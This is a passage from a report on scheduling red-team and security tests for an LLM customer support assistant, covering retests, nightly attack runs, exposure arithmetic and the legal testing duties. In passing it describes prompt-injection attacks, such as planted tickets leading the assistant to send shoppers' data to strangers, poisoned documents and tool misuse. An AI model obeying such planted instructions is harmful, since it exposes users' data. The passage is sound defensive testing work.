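A test on a fixed date doesn't depend on anyone spotting a change, but its result soon goes out of date. *AI Red Teaming* (Das, 2026), an article for the testing company Akto, points out that such a test certifies a configuration that may no longer exist a month later. Akto sells continuous testing, so it gains from that argument, but the support assistant's document store does change every time a shopper opens a ticket. A poorly chosen date can also leave flaws undetected for longer. If the operator tests every January and launches its main update every February, the update isn't tested until 11 months after launch.

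Testing after changes avoids that wait, provided someone recognises the change as a security matter. Das mentions teams that upgrade a model without seeing it that way. Some changes don't involve the operator, such as a supplier rewriting a tool's description. A program can catch many of these changes by recording the system prompt, tool descriptions, permissions and library versions each day and reporting any difference. It can't inspect the provider's model, but asking the model the same few questions each day may reveal a change in its behaviour.

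### The smallest retest after a change

Repeating every test after every edit would cost too much, and most changes affect only part of the system.

| Change | Smallest retest | What testers can usually skip |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's model version | Rerun the tickets and harmless questions from the last round and compare the results case by case | Direct calls to the refund tool, whose code is the same |
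| System instructions | Rerun the same set, with new cases on whatever the edit concerns | Searches of the vector database as A and as B |
| A new document source | Send a marked document through the new route, check its labels, search for it as A and as B, then delete it and search again | Routes that don't share the new import code |
| A new tool | Call it directly with every login, then see whether a planted ticket can reach it, alone or together with the existing tools | Direct searches of the database |
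| A permission change | Try every operation that the affected logins should and shouldn't be able to perform | The model's replies, unless it can now read more text or use more tools |
| A published CVE | Find every copy of the software, check whether an attacker can reach the flawed function, and test that function again after the update | Components that don't use the software |

Small retests can miss the combined effect of several changes. For example, in March, when the assistant can only answer questions, an operator might tolerate tickets that influence its wording. If the operator connects an email tool in June, the same tickets may be able to make the assistant send a shopper's details to a stranger. OWASP advises testers to set aside attacks whose risk the operator accepts, and to reconsider them when the system's context changes. Keeping a record of these attacks saves testers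 from having to rediscover them.

Repairs also change the system, and OWASP's general procedure ends with a retest after them. The retest needs to cover related functions as well as the original attack, because a repair can affect both. For example, a new check on who owns an order could also block legitimate refunds.

### What a nightly test can and can't detect

Das proposes adding attacks to the software pipeline, the automatic steps that run before a release. Whenever a developer changes the model, prompt or tools, the pipeline runs every attack and blocks the release if a serious one succeeds. Das calls this continuous testing, but it runs only when a developer submits a change. A hostile ticket can enter the vector database without such a change, so the operator also needs to run the attacks on a schedule.

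The rule for blocking a release needs to account for chance, because attacks on models succeed at random. Suppose the operator sends 300 attack tickets through a copy of the assistant each night, each with a 0.5% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, at least one will succeed on 78% of nights (1 − 0.995³⁰⁰), even if nothing has changed. If a single success always blocked the release, developers would soon ignore the rule.

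A threshold of five successes a night works better. The operator can expect 1.5, and five or more would occur by chance on about 2% of nights, or seven times a year. If an update raised the success rate to 5%, the count would almost certainly reach five on the first night. If the rate only doubled to 1%, the alarm would go off on fewer than one night in five. Adding up a week's results makes a doubling easier to see, because the expected total rises from about 10 to 21. The refund tool's own checks don't need a threshold. They should give the same answer every time, so one improper payment from a direct call is enough to block a release.

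Running the 300 tickets costs £12 a night, or about £4,400 a year, at 20,000 tokens a run and £2 per million tokens. That is cheap, but the same tickets become less informative as attackers invent new methods. Das suggests making every confirmed finding a permanent test, and warns that a collection nobody has updated for a year covers last year's threats. OWASP also advises testers to review their choice of attacks as the state of the art advances.

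OWASP recommends checking a model's ordinary performance to detect whether someone has permanently altered its behaviour through poisoned data. For the support assistant, the program could also ask a fixed set of harmless questions each night and compare the answers with the shops' actual policies.

### How long does a flaw stay open?

A simple model shows how much an operator gains from testing more often. Suppose tests take place every T days, each test finds a given flaw with probability d, and the operator repairs the flaw R days after testers find it.

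1. The flaw is equally likely to appear on any day between two tests, so it waits T/2 days on average for the next one.
2. Finding it takes 1/d tests on average. The first of these is the next test, and each of the remaining 1/d − 1 tests adds T days.
3. The repair adds R days.

The total is

mean exposure = T/2 + T(1/d − 1) + R

The repair times in the table come from Cobalt's report with the Cyentia Institute, which gave 10 days for the best teams and 249 for the slowest tenth.

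| Tests | Chance of finding the flaw | Repair | Mean exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual | 100% | 10 days | 193 days |
| Quarterly | 100% | 10 days | 56 days |
| Quarterly | 50% | 10 days | 147 days |
| Quarterly | 100% | 249 days | 295 days |
| Daily | 100% | 249 days | 250 days |

A team that repairs flaws slowly gains little from frequent testing. Moving from quarterly to daily tests cuts the time a flaw stays open by about 45 days, while keeping the quarterly tests and repairing flaws in 10 days would cut it by 239. For a team that repairs quickly, the quality of the test matters more. With quarterly tests that find every flaw, a flaw stays open for 56 days on average, compared with 147 days if each test finds only half.

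An operator can also work backwards from the longest average exposure it will accept:

T = (target − R) ÷ (1/d − 1/2)

If the target is to fix flaws an average of 30 days after they appear, and repairs take 10 days, tests that find every flaw could be 40 days apart. If each test finds only half the flaws, the interval falls to about 13 days. If repairs take 249 days, no testing schedule can meet the target.

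The value of d is hard to know. One way to estimate it is to plant ten known flaws in a copy of the system and count how many the testers find without being told about them. If they find six, the best estimate is 60%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The planted flaws may also be easier to find than real ones.

### Where the model fails

The model's assumption that flaws appear evenly over time is doubtful when many of them arrive with updates. If the operator tests each update before release, a flaw the test finds never reaches shoppers, so its exposure is zero.

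The model also assumes that a flaw missed by one test has the same chance of discovery in the next. That is roughly true if different people test the system each time, but not if a program repeats the same attacks. Suppose a program always finds the same half of all flaws and never finds the rest. Its average detection rate is 50%, so the formula gives 147 days for quarterly runs, but half the flaws stay open indefinitely.

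This is a reason to combine nightly automated tests with quarterly human ones. Suppose the nightly program reliably finds 80% of flaws, and the other 20% can be found only by people, who have a 50% chance of finding each one in each quarterly test. If repairs take 10 days, flaws in the first group stay open for about 10.5 days on average and those in the second for about 147, so the overall average is about 38 days (0.8 × 10.5 + 0.2 × 147). With only the quarterly human tests, and the same 50% chance for every flaw, the average would be about 147 days.

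Cobalt's figures are half-lives, while R should be the average repair time. If a team closes a constant share of its open findings each day, the average is the half-life divided by 0.693. This raises the repair times from 10 to 14 days and from 249 to 359 days. With quarterly tests, the slow team's exposure then rises from 295 days to about 405. If a team never fixes some findings, there is no meaningful average.

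Repair time can also depend on a supplier. The Chroma flaw that HiddenLayer first reported in February 2026 still had no listed fix at the end of June. An operator can shorten its exposure by switching to another server or blocking access to the vulnerable one.

Finally, the formula treats every day as equally dangerous. The day after a CVE becomes public is probably worse than the day before, because attackers know where to look. A flaw that permits improper refunds also does more damage per day than one that reveals a tool's name. The formula is useful for comparing schedules but can't predict losses.

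### What do laws and payment rules require?

Lawmakers and industry bodies treat this question differently, as five sets of rules show. Two are articles of the EU's AI Act. The third is the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA (Regulation (EU) 2022/2554), which covers financial firms. The fourth is PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, which card companies enforce through contracts. The fifth is Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315).

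| Rule | Who must comply | What they must test or audit | How often | Are the support assistant's database and API covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model, through adversarial testing | No interval given | No |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Developers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No particular test, but the system must stay secure throughout its life | No interval given | Not while it only serves shoppers |
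| DORA | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Systems that support critical or important functions | Yearly, plus a threat-led penetration test at least every three years for selected firms | Only if a financial firm uses them for such a function |
| PCI DSS, version 4.0.1 | Businesses that handle card data or can affect its security | The systems and networks around that data | Penetration tests every 12 months and after significant changes, and scans every three months | Yes, if card data reaches them |
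| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Compliance with the Act | Yearly from 2028 | No |

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. Das says this currently concerns models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, which Akto believes come from about 5 to 15 companies. These developers must also provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. This could reasonably extend to an API through which someone might steal the model, but not to a customer's vector database. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that this year's amendments did not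 delay it.

Article 55 lets developers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, which is more specific about timing. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) (2025), developers run lighter evaluations at trigger points, which they can define by time, computing power, stage of development or user access. They carry out a full risk assessment at least before putting a model on the market. CSET explains that a significant update to an existing model also calls for the full process.

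The code requires the developer to review its safety framework, the document that describes how it manages risk, every 12 months. The review must happen sooner if there is good reason to think the framework no longer works, for example after a serious incident or near miss. It covers whether the framework is adequate and whether the developer has followed it, and is not a penetration test. For security testing, the code calls for regular independent reviews and frequent red teaming, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. This wording lets the developer choose the dates.

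Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The article doesn't prescribe a testing schedule, but a single test at launch would be weak evidence that a system meets these requirements. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

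*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys. Das, writing in September 2026, describes these duties as if they already applied. Legal 500 notes that lawmakers chose fixed dates and advises companies not to count on another extension.

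Answering shoppers' questions isn't among the high-risk uses that Legal 500 lists. If the operator sold the same software to screen job applicants, Article 15 would matter. The vector database would then be relevant, because an applicant who could plant a passage in it might alter the system's output.

Systems already in use before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. An operator that records changes for its retests can use the same record to check whether an older system has lost its exemption.

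Under DORA, regulators select the financial firms that must have threat-led penetration tests. They can also change the three-year interval between these tests, which imitate attackers known to threaten a particular firm and take place on live systems. The two shops aren't financial firms. But if the operator supplied its assistant to a bank that used it for a critical or important function, the bank would have to include the vector database and API in its yearly tests. The operator would do well to agree in the contract how the bank's testers can reach the database and API without seeing another customer's data.

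**PCI DSS.** The support assistant could come under this standard unintentionally. If a shopper types her card number into a ticket, ingestion copies it into the vector database, and the gateway may copy it into a log. Testers can check for this with an invented card number. If the software removes the number before storage, the operator has a better case for keeping the database out of scope. The refund tool may be in scope anyway because it connects to the payment service. Unlike either article of the AI Act, the standard both sets a maximum interval between tests and requires testing after significant changes, so moving to a new vector database could require a penetration test months before the annual one is due.

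**Illinois.** Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the law requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million and their models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. This requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. The auditor assesses compliance with the Act and the developer's internal controls, and the developer publishes a redacted report. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

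Developers must describe in their frameworks how they protect unreleased model weights. An auditor could check this by reading the records of a penetration test that someone else ran, so the audit isn't necessarily a security test. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shorter interval in the same Act. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using models internally. This is also a reporting deadline, and it doesn't require anyone to attack a system four times a year.

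### Voluntary guidance

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework recommends testing AI systems before deployment and regularly while they are in use. The penetration testing control described earlier, from NIST's catalogue of security controls, leaves the frequency for each organisation to decide. OWASP recommends running its prompt injection test regularly, and at least before deployment.

The British government's code of practice for the cyber security of AI, published in January 2025, calls for testing before deployment and advises developers to treat a major update as a new version of the model, with a new round of security testing. The European standards body ETSI used the code as the basis for its technical specification on AI security, TS 104 223. It is hard to decide which updates to the support assistant count as major. Adding the refund tool clearly would count, and a one-line change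 to a metadata filter might too if it lets shop A read shop B's chunks.

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, calls for adversarial testing every three months. The company behind it, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also arranges insurance for agents, so it has a financial reason to want fewer failures, but it also benefits when customers seek certification. A buyer can easily check whether tests happen quarterly, but that may not be often enough for an assistant whose tools change every week.

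### Published schedules

ASAPP, which makes AI agents for customer service, has announced a testing programme similar to the one the support assistant would need. According to Help Net Security's *ASAPP expands adversarial testing for enterprise AI systems*, the company uses Promptfoo to run automated tests for more than 50 kinds of vulnerability and tracks the attack success rate for each model update. The tests cover poisoned documents, theft from the knowledge base, leaks between sessions and misuse of tools.

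This example shows what a company can measure repeatedly, but the description comes from ASAPP itself and gives no success rates. ASAPP also relies on automated graders, which it says reduce human bias. An outsider would need the graders' error rates as well as the scores to judge whether one model update was safer than another.

OpenAI times its external red teaming to major releases rather than a calendar. That schedule suits a developer whose main changes come in large, numbered versions. An operator who used it for the support assistant would miss most changes, since someone may edit the prompt on Tuesday and add a document source on Thursday. Gray Swan follows a third pattern, running repeated public contests.

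### Which intervals rest on evidence?

Testing after changes has the best experimental support. In the phishing study described earlier, the same prompt wording could affect two models very differently, so an old result may be a poor guide to how a new combination of model and prompt will behave. Good evidence also supports updating the attacks, since CAISI's testers succeeded far more often with new attacks than with existing ones.

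Fixed testing intervals have much weaker support. Annual and quarterly tests are convenient for budgets and audits, but the same schedule applies whether a system changes daily or hasn't changed in months. Cobalt's figures on continuous programmes don't show which interval works best.

A reasonable starting schedule for the support assistant could look like this.

| When | What to run | Basis for the timing |
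|---|---|---|
| Before each change goes live, and after each repair | The smallest relevant retest | Experiments showing that results depend on the configuration |
| When a relevant CVE appears | A check of versions and of who can reach the flaw, on the same day if possible | Known attacks on published flaws, though they don't establish an exact deadline |
| Every night | Saved attacks and harmless questions | The exposure model and the low cost |
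| Every three months | New attacks devised by people | Convention |
| Every year | A full test across all components | Convention, or a legal or contractual duty |

The operator can replace the conventional intervals with better ones by recording four dates for each flaw: when it entered the system, when a test could first have found it, when a test did find it, and when the repair went live. The first date is often in the change logs. If updates introduced most of the flaws, the operator can move some of the budget for quarterly tests to tests before release. If testers keep finding year-old flaws that earlier rounds missed, the operator would do better to change the testers or their methods than to repeat the same test more often.
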